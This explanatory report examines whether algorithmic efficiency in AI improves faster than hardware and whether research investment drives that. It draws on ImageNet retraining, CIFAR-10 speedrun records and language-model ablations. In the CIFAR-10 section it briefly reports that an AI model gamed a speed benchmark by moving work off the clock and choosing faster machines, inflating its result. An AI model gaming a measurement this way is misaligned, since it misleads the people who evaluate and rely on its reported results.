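# Research investment and the pace of algorithmic progress relative to hardware

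## The claim, and how algorithmic and hardware gains are measured

Most current artificial intelligence (AI) uses neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. To train a network, a computer runs examples through it, compares the output with the desired one, adjusts the numbers slightly, and repeats. Researchers count the arithmetic this takes in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and call the total the training computation, or "compute".

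The cost of achieving a given result falls year by year. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give the example of GPT-3, a language model that cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. Such costs fall partly because better chips perform more operations per dollar, and partly because better methods need fewer operations for the same result. Better chips help everyone who buys them, but better methods may help only with the problems people have worked on. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the balance between chips and methods shifts with the money, computing power and researcher attention a problem receives.

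### What the 2020 claim was

The best-known statement on this question comes from Hernandez and Brown (2020), two OpenAI researchers, in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier from 2012. Moore's law would have cut the cost 11-fold over the same period. From this and a few smaller comparisons, they drew a more general conclusion, which has stronger and weaker versions.

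The paper's discussion says only that in "high investment areas of AI", better algorithms were having "a similar-sized effect" to the one Moore's law had on hardware in the past. The conclusion goes further, saying that models for "high interest tasks" are getting cheaper to train faster than Moore's law would predict. (Interest and investment usually go together, but they are different things.) OpenAI made the firmest claim in the summary of the accompanying blog post, writing that for tasks with high levels of recent investment "algorithmic progress has yielded more gains than classical hardware efficiency". Later in the post, it wrote only that algorithmic gains "might outpace" hardware gains, and explained in parentheses that investment here means researcher time, computing power or both.

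Whichever wording one takes, the claim as people usually repeat it bundles three propositions:

1. In tasks that attract heavy investment, algorithms improve faster than hardware.
2. In tasks that attract little investment, they do not.
3. Investment is what makes the difference.

In 2020, only the proposition about heavily funded tasks had direct evidence. Hernandez and Brown measured progress in image recognition, translation, Go and the video game Dota 2, and they say that all of these had received a lot of researcher time or computing power. They had no neglected task for comparison. They thought the same techniques might bring only small gains on "certain reasoning tasks", and they called it an open question how far their trends would carry over. Testing the contrast requires measuring progress on problems that few people have worked on, which is difficult because such problems seldom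 have a benchmark with a long record.

Even a clean contrast would not establish the cause. Progress may attract funding, because researchers and funders like problems that are already yielding results, and Hernandez and Brown warn that highly funded problems might be a biased sample for this reason. Gains in one task can also come from research done for another, which is called spillover. Hernandez and Brown credit most of the improvement over AlexNet to techniques that are "relatively task-agnostic", such as ways of keeping signals stable as they pass through many layers. If a neglected task can use these techniques without funding their development, its own funding is a poor guide to how fast its algorithms improve. Evidence on causation would have to come from cases where investment changed for reasons unrelated to a task's promise, which would show whether efficiency then changed too.

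### How to measure a gain in algorithms

The usual measures of AI progress do not help much in comparing algorithmic gains with hardware gains. Benchmarks use different units, and even within one unit, gains of the same size can differ in difficulty. Going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy, for example, is far more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Hernandez and Brown therefore held performance constant and measured how the training compute needed to reach it changed over time.

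Algorithmic efficiency here means how little training computation a method needs to reach a fixed level of performance, called the performance threshold. The threshold for AlexNet-level performance was 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with an answer counted as correct if the right label was among the network's five best guesses. AlexNet took 3.1 teraflop/s-days to reach it. A teraflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a trillion operations a second. GoogLeNet, published in September 2014, took 0.71 teraflop/s-days, so algorithmic efficiency at this threshold had risen by a factor of about 4.3 in a little over two years.

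This measure starts only when a method first reaches the threshold, so it leaves out whatever AlexNet itself contributed over the methods of 2011. Hernandez and Brown thought that reaching a level of performance for the first time probably accounts for most progress.

Factors measured over different periods are hard to compare, so researchers convert them into a doubling time, the time an efficiency measure takes to double. If the doubling time is T years, efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(t/T) over t years. Moore's law, with a doubling time of two years, gives 2^(1/2), or about 1.41x, a year and 2^(7/2), or about 11x, over seven years, which is the 11x in the 2020 comparison. Conversely, a total factor F over t years corresponds to a doubling time of t × ln 2 / ln F. GoogLeNet's 4.3x in 27 months gives a doubling time of 13 months. Hernandez and Brown report a doubling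 time of 16 months, or 1.68x a year, for the whole period to 2019.

Small differences in the rate of progress compound into large differences in the total gain. Over seven years, a 16-month doubling time gives a 38-fold gain, while a 24-month doubling time gives 11-fold.

The compute-equivalent gain is the factor by which an older method's computation would have to grow for it to match a newer method. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design for handling text. At a scale of 10^15 operations the gain was 6.3x, meaning that the LSTM would have needed 6.3 times the computation to do as well. At 3 × 10^16 operations the gain was 26x. It rose without any new invention, because the Transformer makes better use of additional computation. An improvement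 of this kind is scale-dependent, so a single figure for it is misleading unless the scale is also given.

Effective compute is the physical computation used in training multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some base year. If a laboratory uses 10^24 operations on a training run, with methods eight times as efficient as those of the base year, its effective compute is 8 × 10^24 operations, which is how many the old methods would have needed to achieve the same result.

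Estimates differ in whether they include gains from better training data, so they are not interchangeable. Epoch AI's essay uses "software progress" for any fall in the computation needed for a fixed capability, whether from better algorithms or better training data, and its author thinks data accounts for much of it. In the ImageNet comparison, every network was trained on the same pictures, so its figure includes no contribution from data.

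### How to measure a gain in hardware

On the hardware side there is a choice of yardsticks, and it matters more than one might expect.

Moore's law, which dates from 1965, is the oldest of these measures. An integrated circuit held 64 transistors that year, and the processor in the iPhone 11, from 2019, has 8.5 billion. That is 27 doublings in 54 years, or one every two years. More transistors generally mean more arithmetic, but a transistor count leaves out the chip's price and electricity use. When Hernandez and Brown compared an 11x hardware gain with a 44x algorithmic gain, they used the historical rate of Moore's law as a stand-in for hardware efficiency. This was reasonable for that period. Pilz, Heim and Brown cite an estimate that the computation a dollar bought on AI chips doubled roughly every two years between 2006 and 2021, which is the same rate.

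Epoch AI measured hardware gains directly, using chip sales from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. The average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, gives a slower long-run rate, a doubling about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that computation per chip rose 1.6x a year in the largest machines built for AI between 2019 and 2025. This was faster than the 1.38x a year for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision, because the leading machines use the leading chips.

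Efficiency per unit of energy has grown more slowly than computation per chip. Pilz and colleagues put it at 1.34x a year for the leading machines. For leading chips alone, Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. (The chips overview repeats the 40% but attaches a doubling time of 2.7 years to it, which cannot be right: 1.4x a year doubles in about two.)

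| Yardstick | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency, AlexNet-level image classification | 2012–2019 | 1.68x | 16 months | Hernandez and Brown |
| Computation per chip, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.6x | 18 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computation per dollar, AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.49x | 21 months | Epoch AI |
| Transistors per chip, Moore's law | since 1965 | 1.41x | 24 months | Hernandez and Brown |
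| Computation per watt, leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 1.34x | 28 months | Pilz and colleagues |
| Computation per dollar, successive chip generations | since early 2010s | 1.32x | 30 months | Epoch AI |

Several of the doubling times and yearly factors here were converted using the formula above. Algorithms improved faster than hardware in every row, but their lead over computation per chip is too small to support a strong conclusion, given that the periods differ.

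In a comparison of two Nvidia chips, hardware improved faster than algorithms per chip but more slowly per dollar. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 of 2025 delivers roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 at about 5.5 times the price after inflation, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. Over nine years, that is a doubling every 14 months per chip and every 21 months per dollar. The 16-month doubling time for algorithmic efficiency in image classification falls between the two.

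The choice of years can have the same effect. Epoch AI found that computation per dollar grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Hardware progress would look nearly stalled if measured only over the first period, but faster than the ImageNet trend if measured only over the second.

Computation per dollar is the relevant measure for a developer with a fixed budget, while computation per watt matters more when a site's electricity supply is the limit. Since the 2020 claim is about cost and investment, computation per dollar seems the natural default here. However, it is affected by profit margins as well as engineering, because a chip's price includes the seller's profit. Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at what outside customers pay and Google's at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. At those prices,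 Google's TPU v6e offered about two and a half times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025, and part of that gap comes from Nvidia's margin.

Some gains depend on both hardware and algorithms, or are counted as neither. Chips have become faster partly by using less precise numbers, with 8 or 4 bits instead of the once-standard 32, and this works only because AI developers found ways to train networks at that precision. Hernandez and Brown excluded these savings from their algorithmic figure, along with savings from keeping chips busier. The omissions can be large. Hernandez and Brown report that in DAWNBench, a public contest to train networks quickly and cheaply, the cost of reaching 92.9% accuracy on ImageNet fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184, in less than a year. Algorithmic efficiency at the same accuracy improved 10x over four years. Better chips,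 cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of the hardware all contributed to the lower cost.

A similar gap between rated speed and useful work appears when companies run models after training. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6x in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6x.

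### How the gains combine

Pilz, Heim and Brown describe the link between money and results as two conversions in a row. Hardware turns dollars into operations, and algorithms turn operations into performance. When the algorithmic gain is the same at every scale, this reduces to a product:

effective compute = spending × computation per dollar × algorithmic gain

Growth factors multiply in the same way. If in one year a developer doubles its spending, chips deliver 1.5x as much compute per dollar and algorithms become 1.7x as efficient, effective compute grows by a factor of 5.1 (2 × 1.5 × 1.7).

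Hernandez and Brown estimated the growth in effective compute for the largest experiments between 2012 and 2018. Physical computation grew 300,000x and algorithmic efficiency 25x (the 44x figure includes one more year), so effective compute grew 7.5 million times. They call this section of their paper more speculative than the rest. They also split the 300,000x, attributing 8x to six years of Moore's law and the remaining 37,500x to larger budgets and the ability to use many chips at once. Because the factors multiply, it is fair to divide the credit by their logarithms, which gives spending and parallel use about two thirds of the growth, algorithms a fifth, and hardware efficiency an eighth.

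So algorithms could improve more than hardware efficiency, as the claim says, and still account for only a small part of overall progress. This is easy to miss because "hardware" sometimes means efficiency alone and sometimes also includes the quantity of chips. Hernandez and Brown write that they are unsure whether hardware or algorithms contributed more over the period. Hardware efficiency rose 8x, and they considered their 25x figure for algorithms an underestimate, so their doubt makes sense only if "hardware" there includes the far larger quantity of chips that developers bought.

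More recent figures can be broken down the same way. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, shows the training computation of frontier language models growing 5x a year since 2020 and training costs growing 3.5x a year. Dividing the first by the second gives about 1.4x a year for hardware efficiency, close to the 1.49x from chip sales. The software factor is much less certain. Epoch AI's newsletter essay offers a best guess of 10x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x, and the published estimates it collects run from about 1.1x to 300x. Even 2x would exceed the hardware gain. But the software factor includes better data, so it cannot by itself confirm a claim about algorithms.

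If an improvement is scale-dependent, like the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the algorithmic gain rises with the amount of computation, and therefore with spending. The factors in the product are then no longer independent, so a developer that only buys more chips will appear to have better algorithms as well.

"Investment" also needs to be split into its level and its growth. Suppose one task receives $1 billion every year for a decade, while another's annual funding grows from $10 million to $320 million in five years. The first task has the higher level throughout those five years but no growth. OpenAI's summary refers to "high levels of recent investment", but the figures Hernandez and Brown cite are about growth. Private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, and investment through public offerings and acquisitions rose from $5 billion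 to $23 billion. The combined total rose about fivefold, or about 32% a year. These figures cover AI as a whole and don't show how much went into image classification.

Hernandez and Brown thought this rise in investment had probably been important in sustaining the observed pace of algorithmic progress. If each further doubling of efficiency takes more research than the last, as economists' models of research often assume, progress will slow unless investment keeps growing, even if investment is already high. A forecaster who expects AI spending to level off would then have to lower the forecast rate of algorithmic progress as well as the growth in computation. If the pace depends only on the level of investment, the forecaster can leave the algorithmic rate unchanged.

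## Retraining experiments on images, translation and games

Hernandez and Brown obtained their ImageNet figure by retraining networks from different years under similar conditions. Their results for translation, Go and Dota 2 come from a few published or estimated values for training compute, so they are weaker evidence.

### The ImageNet measurement

Hernandez and Brown trained 15 image classifiers, mostly from ready-made code, and noted when each first matched the 79.1% accuracy of their AlexNet. For a sixteenth, EfficientNet-b0, they got the figures from its designers. They then counted the computation each network had used up to that point:

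training computation = 3 × operations per image × images per epoch × epochs

An epoch is one pass through the training set, which here holds 1.28 million images. The operations per image are those needed to run the network once on one image. Calculating how to adjust the network afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total includes a factor of three. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) use the same rule in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. The formula printed in Hernandez and Brown's appendix omits the 3, but their totals include it. AlexNet needed 0.77 billion operations per image and 90 epochs, for a total of 2.7 × 10^17 operations, or 3.1 teraflop/s-days. EfficientNet-b0 needed 0.39 billion operations per image and four epochs, for a total of 6.0 × 10^15 operations, 44 times fewer than AlexNet.

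Six networks held the record for the cheapest route to this accuracy at some point:

| Network | Date | Epochs needed | Billion operations per image | Teraflop/s-days | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | June 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 3.1 | 1x |
| GoogLeNet | September 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 0.71 | 4.3x |
| MobileNet | April 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 11x |
| ShuffleNet | July 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 21x |
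| ShuffleNet v2 | June 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 25x |
| EfficientNet-b0 | May 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 0.069 | 44x |

The gains came from needing fewer epochs and using less compute per epoch, in widely varying proportions. GoogLeNet uses 2.6 times as much compute per image as AlexNet but learns so much faster that it needs less in total. ShuffleNet needs three times as many epochs as GoogLeNet, but each takes so little compute that its total is lower. EfficientNet-b0 needs 22 times fewer epochs than AlexNet and half the compute per epoch, which reduces total compute 44-fold. On a logarithmic scale, fewer epochs account for about four fifths of that reduction.

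Most of the networks never held the record for training efficiency. VGG-11 is more accurate than AlexNet when fully trained, but it needed 38% more computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy. Hernandez and Brown note that most research reports improvements in performance, not efficiency, so the trend in training efficiency was to some extent a by-product of other work. MobileNet and both versions of ShuffleNet came from research on networks efficient enough to run on phones. The computation needed to run a network fell at a similar pace to the computation needed to train one. After five years, ShuffleNet matched AlexNet with 18x less computation per image, which means efficiency doubled every 15 months. So even within image classification, it is hard to say which investment produced the gain in training efficiency.

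Hernandez and Brown attribute the 44x gain to several techniques but don't claim to have properly separated their effects. One is batch normalisation, which keeps signals at a steady size between layers. Its inventors reported that it cut the computation needed to match another network, Inception, by a factor of 14. Another is choosing a network of the right size for the target accuracy. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50, a large network from 2015, to suit AlexNet's accuracy, it became 2.1x more efficient.

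Such attributions are imprecise, because the saving from a technique depends on which others are in use. Jordan (2024) tested this in *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU*, using a set of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes. Adding one technique to a fairly plain training method cut the epochs needed from 21 to 18. Removing it from his finished method raised them from 9.9 to 12.8. The technique saved about three epochs in both cases, but that was 14% of the epochs needed without it in the first case and 23% in the second.

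The last step in the ImageNet record, from ShuffleNet v2 to EfficientNet-b0, improved training efficiency by 1.8x. EfficientNet's designers attributed much of their network's performance to architecture search, in which a program tries out many designs. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, so their 44x figure includes the reduction in training computation but not the computation used in the search. This omission matters for a question about investment, because a laboratory with a large budget can spend heavily on finding a design that takes little computation to train.

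### Translation, Go and Dota 2

The other tasks improved faster, over much shorter periods:

| Task and level matched | Newer system | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, AlexNet | EfficientNet-b0 | 44x | 7 years | 16 months |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-b1 | 10x | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation, Seq2Seq | Transformer | 61x | 3 years | 6 months |
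| English–French translation, GNMT | Transformer | 9x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | 8x | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2, OpenAI Five | OpenAI Five Rerun | 5x | 2 months | 25 days |

For translation, Hernandez and Brown used WMT-14, a standard test that scores a program by how closely its output overlaps with human translations. They took an existing estimate that Seq2Seq, an early neural translation system, used 4.0 × 10^19 operations in training. The smaller version of the Transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 in its full training run, and its designers told Hernandez and Brown that it had passed Seq2Seq about a fifth of the way through. Dividing 4.0 × 10^19 by a fifth of 3.3 × 10^18 gives a 61x reduction in the operations needed to match Seq2Seq.

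Both translation results measure the effect of the same invention, the Transformer, so they give little idea of how often such inventions occur. The 61x figure also compares a single Transformer with what OpenAI's table lists as a Seq2Seq "ensemble", several networks whose answers are combined. Some of the reduction in compute may come from needing only one network.

The figures for Go and Dota 2 are not comparable with the others, as Hernandez and Brown say, because they track one research group over months rather than a whole field over years. AlphaZero's full training run used an estimated 4.4x less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it matched AlphaGo Zero after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps, so it needed about 8x less computation to reach the same level. A group building a system for the first time uses computation on ideas that fail and parts it later replaces, much of which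 it can avoid when it builds the system again. That saving is real but happens only once per system, so a 25-day doubling time is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

Rule changes also complicate the Dota 2 comparison. The game's publisher made them about every two weeks during the ten months in which OpenAI trained the original system, so that system had to keep adapting, while Rerun trained from scratch on the final version. Hernandez and Brown could not say how much of the 5x gain came from this difference. They conclude only that further gains of 3x in Go and 5x in Dota 2 over the following five years would be enough for both to overtake image classification.

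### How much the ImageNet figures depend on choices

The 10x for ResNet-50 does not match OpenAI's own table, which lists 17 teraflop/s-days for ResNet-50 and 0.75 for EfficientNet-b1, a ratio of about 23. Most likely, the 0.75 leaves out the factor of three. EfficientNet-b1 took 71 epochs to match ResNet-50, so if the 0.75 included the factor, the network would need only 0.24 billion operations per image, less than the 0.39 billion of the smaller EfficientNet-b0. Without the factor, the figure is a plausible 0.71 billion. With the factor included, as it is for the other networks, EfficientNet-b1 would have used about 2.25 teraflop/s-days, a gain of 7.6x.

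Over the 52 months between the dates in OpenAI's table, a gain of 23x would mean a doubling time of 12 months, 10x would mean 16 months, and 7.6x would mean 18 months. All of these are faster than Moore's law, so the error barely affects the comparison with hardware. But it does weaken the evidence from the closely matching doubling times of 16 and 17 months, which Hernandez and Brown took as a sign that the choice of threshold matters little.

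The 44x gain over AlexNet depends on how much of AlexNet's training is counted. Its accuracy rose very slowly at the end of training and had already reached 78.8% after 62 of the 90 epochs. Hernandez and Brown calculate that the gain would have been 30x if training had stopped there, which is still well above the 11x from Moore's law.

A change to the learning rate mattered more. The learning rate sets how far the training program adjusts the network at each step. The standard recipe cut it by a factor of ten every 30 epochs, and accuracy jumped each time. Many of the newer networks therefore reached AlexNet's accuracy at exactly epoch 31, whatever their other merits. Hernandez and Brown lowered the rate smoothly instead, which often raised the measured efficiency by 2–4x. They left AlexNet on its original schedule.

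They do not give the effect for each network. But if the 25x for ShuffleNet v2 includes a factor of 2 to 4 from the new schedule, only 6x to 12x remains for everything else, and Moore's law gives 8x over the same six years. The 44x may not be affected in the same way, since EfficientNet's designers ran their own training. If a better schedule counts as an algorithmic improvement, as one can argue it should, a fair test would also give AlexNet a schedule designed to reach its final accuracy quickly.

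Other choices lower the estimate. Researchers tune networks for the accuracy they reach at the end of training, so AlexNet was the only network in the comparison tuned for AlexNet's level of accuracy. Hernandez and Brown argue that tuning the others for that level could only increase their lead. The AlexNet code they used probably also started from better initial values than the original did. Still, the 44x is only four times the gain from Moore's law, and a single decision about the learning rate often made a two- to fourfold difference. Algorithms probably improved faster than hardware here, but the margin is too uncertain to give to two digits.

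The remaining choice is the performance threshold. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that an easy threshold makes algorithms look unimportant, because older networks can reach it with a little more computation. Older networks may need an arbitrarily large amount of computation to reach a hard threshold, which makes algorithms seem to explain nearly all the progress. In an appendix, they estimate how fast the required computation halves at five levels of accuracy, counting only the network's first guess. They based these estimates on a statistical model of published results rather than on retraining.

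| Accuracy to reach (first guess) | Estimated halving time |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.67 months |

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the estimated pace can vary about tenfold with the accuracy threshold. Almost all of that spread comes from the 88% level, slightly above what the best networks of 2021 achieved without extra training data. Between 60% and 84%, the halving time changes by a factor of only 1.4. AlexNet's accuracy on this measure is about 63%, where the model implies a halving time of under 8 months, while Hernandez and Brown measured 16 months. Over the ordinary range of accuracies, the estimation method therefore makes more difference than the threshold. The apparent lead of algorithms over hardware grows as the target gets harder.

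### No neglected task to compare with

These corrections do not address the study's main weakness as evidence about investment, which is that it includes no neglected task for comparison. Hernandez and Brown also restricted their claim to tasks on which researchers agreed there had been large progress, and a sample of successful tasks would show fast progress even if funding made no difference.

Comparing the four tasks with one another does not show how investment affects the pace of progress either. Translation improved faster than image classification, but Hernandez and Brown do not report how much money, researcher time or computing power went into each.

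An experiment by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy is closer to the case of a task that researchers no longer work on. In 2022 he rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits from postcodes, one of the earliest practical uses of a neural network trained the way such networks are today. It had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers and learned from 7,291 tiny images. The original took three days to train on a workstation, while Karpathy's copy took about 90 seconds on a laptop. This speedup of roughly 3,000 times gives an idea of how much hardware had contributed.

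He then applied techniques from the intervening 33 years, keeping the network's size and the training images the same. Mistakes on 2,007 test digits fell from 82 to 32. The largest improvements came from randomly shifting the training images by a pixel and from dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it cannot simply memorise the examples. Erdil and Besiroglu say the experiment used no additional computation, but Karpathy reported that his changes almost quadrupled the training time. The lower error therefore came with longer training, and the experiment does not provide a figure for algorithmic efficiency.

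The experiment does illustrate spillover, because the network benefited from 33 years of research even though nobody had spent that time improving it. But a miniature Transformer of about the same size and computational requirements did worse than the old design, and Karpathy thought that several other modern techniques only become relevant in much larger networks. These include residual connections, one of the techniques to which Hernandez and Brown attribute the ImageNet gains. If Karpathy is right, research on well-funded tasks may do little for a neglected one as long as the neglected task's networks stay small.

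### Image-training records after 2019

By 2020, Hernandez and Brown regarded language modelling and games as the areas attracting the most attention and investment. If attention drives algorithmic efficiency, progress in image classification should have slowed once researchers moved elsewhere. This is only a rough test, because spending on image classification could have kept rising while its share of the total fell.

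OpenAI announced in 2020 that it would publicly track efficiency records for ImageNet, but the table in its post ends with the EfficientNet results of May 2019. The DAWNBench contest runs slightly later. Stanford DAWN's *DAWNBench* dates the $12.60 entry, the endpoint of the 184-fold fall in cost, to September 2018. Hernandez and Brown give September 2017, which cannot be right because the contest had barely begun. The starting point is also uncertain. In *DAWNBench v1 Deep Learning Benchmark Results*, the organisers put the cost of their original entry at $1,112.64, which makes the fall 88-fold.

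Most of the fall came within eight months, as the best price among the later entries went from $358 in January 2018 to $49 in April and $12.60 in September, a 28-fold drop. The next record, $7.43, came 18 months later, in March 2020, and was only a 1.7-fold improvement. But the slowdown began while image classification was still a central subject, and early entrants could make savings that nobody had tried before. These prices also don't isolate the effect of algorithms. The organisers removed the optimisations from the leading CIFAR-10 entry one at a time and found that it needed changes to software, hardware and training method together (Stanford DAWN, *An Analysis of DAWNBench v1, a Time-to-Accuracy Benchmark for Deep Learning*, 2018). DAWNBench stopped taking entries on 27 March 2020, just when the natural test would have begun.

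CIFAR-10 has a longer record because enthusiasts kept competing to train models to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on a single chip. Reported human accuracy on these images is also 94%. Competitors usually use Nvidia's A100, and keeping the chip the same removes most of the effect of better hardware.

| Date | Method | Time to 94% on one A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | David Page | about 10.4 s (converted from 26 s on an older chip, the V100) |
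| 2023 | hlb-CIFAR10 | 6.3 s |
| April 2024 | Jordan | 3.29 s |
| after April 2024 | Jordan, with a new optimiser | 2.59 s |
| by 2026 | Hiverge | 1.98 s |
| 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.83 s |

Training time continued to fall, dropping 5.7-fold in about seven years from Page's method to the latest record, so speed doubled roughly every 33 months. The starting point is open to dispute, because *hlb-CIFAR10* began with a reproduction of Page's method that took 18.1 seconds on an A100. Measured from there, the doubling time is 25 months. Both rates are much slower than the 16-month doubling on ImageNet before 2019, and slightly slower than Moore's law.

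The pace was uneven. In April 2018 the best single-chip entry in Stanford DAWN's standings took 5 minutes 41 seconds on a V100. Page needed 26 seconds on the same type of chip in 2019, a 13-fold gain in about a year, while the contest was active. Over roughly the next four years, the time fell only about 1.7-fold. Then a few people began working on the record again, and it fell 3.4-fold in three years. This pattern seems consistent with progress depending on effort, though the early gains were also the easiest.

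The most recent record offers a small piece of evidence on the same side. Fulcrum, in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, gave several AI models the task of beating Hiverge's time. Claude Fable 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, succeeded by training on shrunken pictures first and moving to full size later. This trick had long been standard in speed contests on ImageNet, yet none of the public CIFAR-10 records had used it. A known idea that sits unused for years suggests that the limit was attention, not a shortage of ideas. (The model also tried to improve its time by moving work off the clock and by picking faster machines. Fulcrum removed these effects, which cut its apparent gain from 22% to 7.6%.)

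Gains from research on language models only partly carry over to CIFAR-10. Jordan, in *cifar10 airbench*, reached 2.59 seconds with Muon, an optimiser (a rule for adjusting the network) that competitors also use to train small language models quickly. Later refinements helped much less. *Turbo-Muon* (2025) reports a faster version of the optimiser that cut a CIFAR-10 run on a newer chip from 1.359 to 1.348 seconds. In *Beyond Muon* (2026), another alternative was competitive on CIFAR-10, but its main advantages appeared in large Transformers. Researchers still use image tasks to test methods whose main use is elsewhere. For example, *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) uses both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

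The CIFAR-10 record cannot settle the question. It is measured in seconds, while Hernandez and Brown counted operations, and some of the time savings come from keeping the chip busier. One such step in Jordan's 2024 method cut the time by 14% without changing the training. Operation counts exist for only part of the period. Between Jordan's 2024 paper and his later code, the count fell 1.2x at 94% accuracy, from 3.6 × 10^14 to 2.9 × 10^14, and 2.3x at 96% accuracy, from 7.2 × 10^15 to 3.1 × 10^15. Since progress was faster at the harder target, it may be slow at 94% partly because that target has become too easy to leave much room for improvement.

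A comparison over a longer period supports the same conclusion. The best method of 2011 reached only 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and Jordan calculates that it used 26 times as much computation as his 2024 method needs for 94%. Efficiency therefore doubled at least every 33 months over those 13 years, and the true rate at the 80.5% level must be higher, because the newer method makes less than a third as many mistakes. In the equivalent contest for a small language model, the record time fell from 45 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds in under two years, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. Most of that fall came in the first year, when the time dropped to 3 minutes. DAWNBench also began with rapid gains on images, so the contrast may reflect the age of each contest as much as where the money went.

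## Retraining experiments on language models

Language modelling attracts more money, computing power and researcher attention than any other AI task. If heavy investment makes algorithms improve faster than hardware, the effect should be easiest to see here. Since 2025, several groups have retrained older and newer language models under matched conditions, much as Hernandez and Brown did for image classifiers. Whether they find that algorithms improved faster than hardware depends on how much computation the training run uses and on whether better data counts as a better algorithm.

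A language model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Researchers score it by its loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. A fixed loss can serve as the performance threshold, just as a fixed accuracy does for images.

### Removing improvements one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the efficiency gains of 2012 to 2023, which an earlier statistical study had estimated at about 22,000x. They began with ablations, in which they put one older component back into a modern design and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

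Their test model was a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. No single change doubled its efficiency:

| Newer component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87x |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67x |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44x |
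| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17x |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09x |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | under 1.05x |

The gains were smaller in combination than separately. When Gundlach and colleagues put back four old components at once, to approximate the original Transformer of 2017, the separate results predicted a 3.55x loss of efficiency. The measured loss was 1.33x. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7x and the measured gain 7.9x. They suggest that an old part does worse in a new system than it did in its own, as a Model T engine would in a modern car. (Both measured figures come from curves fitted to many runs. Individual training runs gave 2.7x and 5.9x, so the size of the shortfall is itself uncertain.)

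At this scale, everything they tested combines to less than 10x. They also collected published estimates for improvements they could not test: about 2x for mixture of experts (a design that runs only part of the network on each token), 3x for better data, and 1.6x for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the total to only about 76x.

### Two improvements that grow with scale

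To explain the rest, Gundlach and colleagues looked for scale-dependent improvements. They trained modern Transformers, 2017-style Transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 29 million for the Transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. All the models learned from the same collection of web text. For each family they fitted a curve of the form

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

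where C is the training computation. The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α determines how quickly the rest falls as computation grows. It came to 0.093 for the modern Transformer, 0.089 for the 2017 version and 0.067 for the LSTM.

Setting the modern Transformer's loss equal to the LSTM's and solving for the LSTM's computation gives a compute-equivalent gain proportional to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's computation. Each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation multiplies this gain by about 2.4. The gain was 7.9x at a loss the Transformer reaches with about 10^15 operations, and 29x at a loss it reaches with about 3 × 10^16. These are close to the 6.3x and 26x in Epoch AI's essay.

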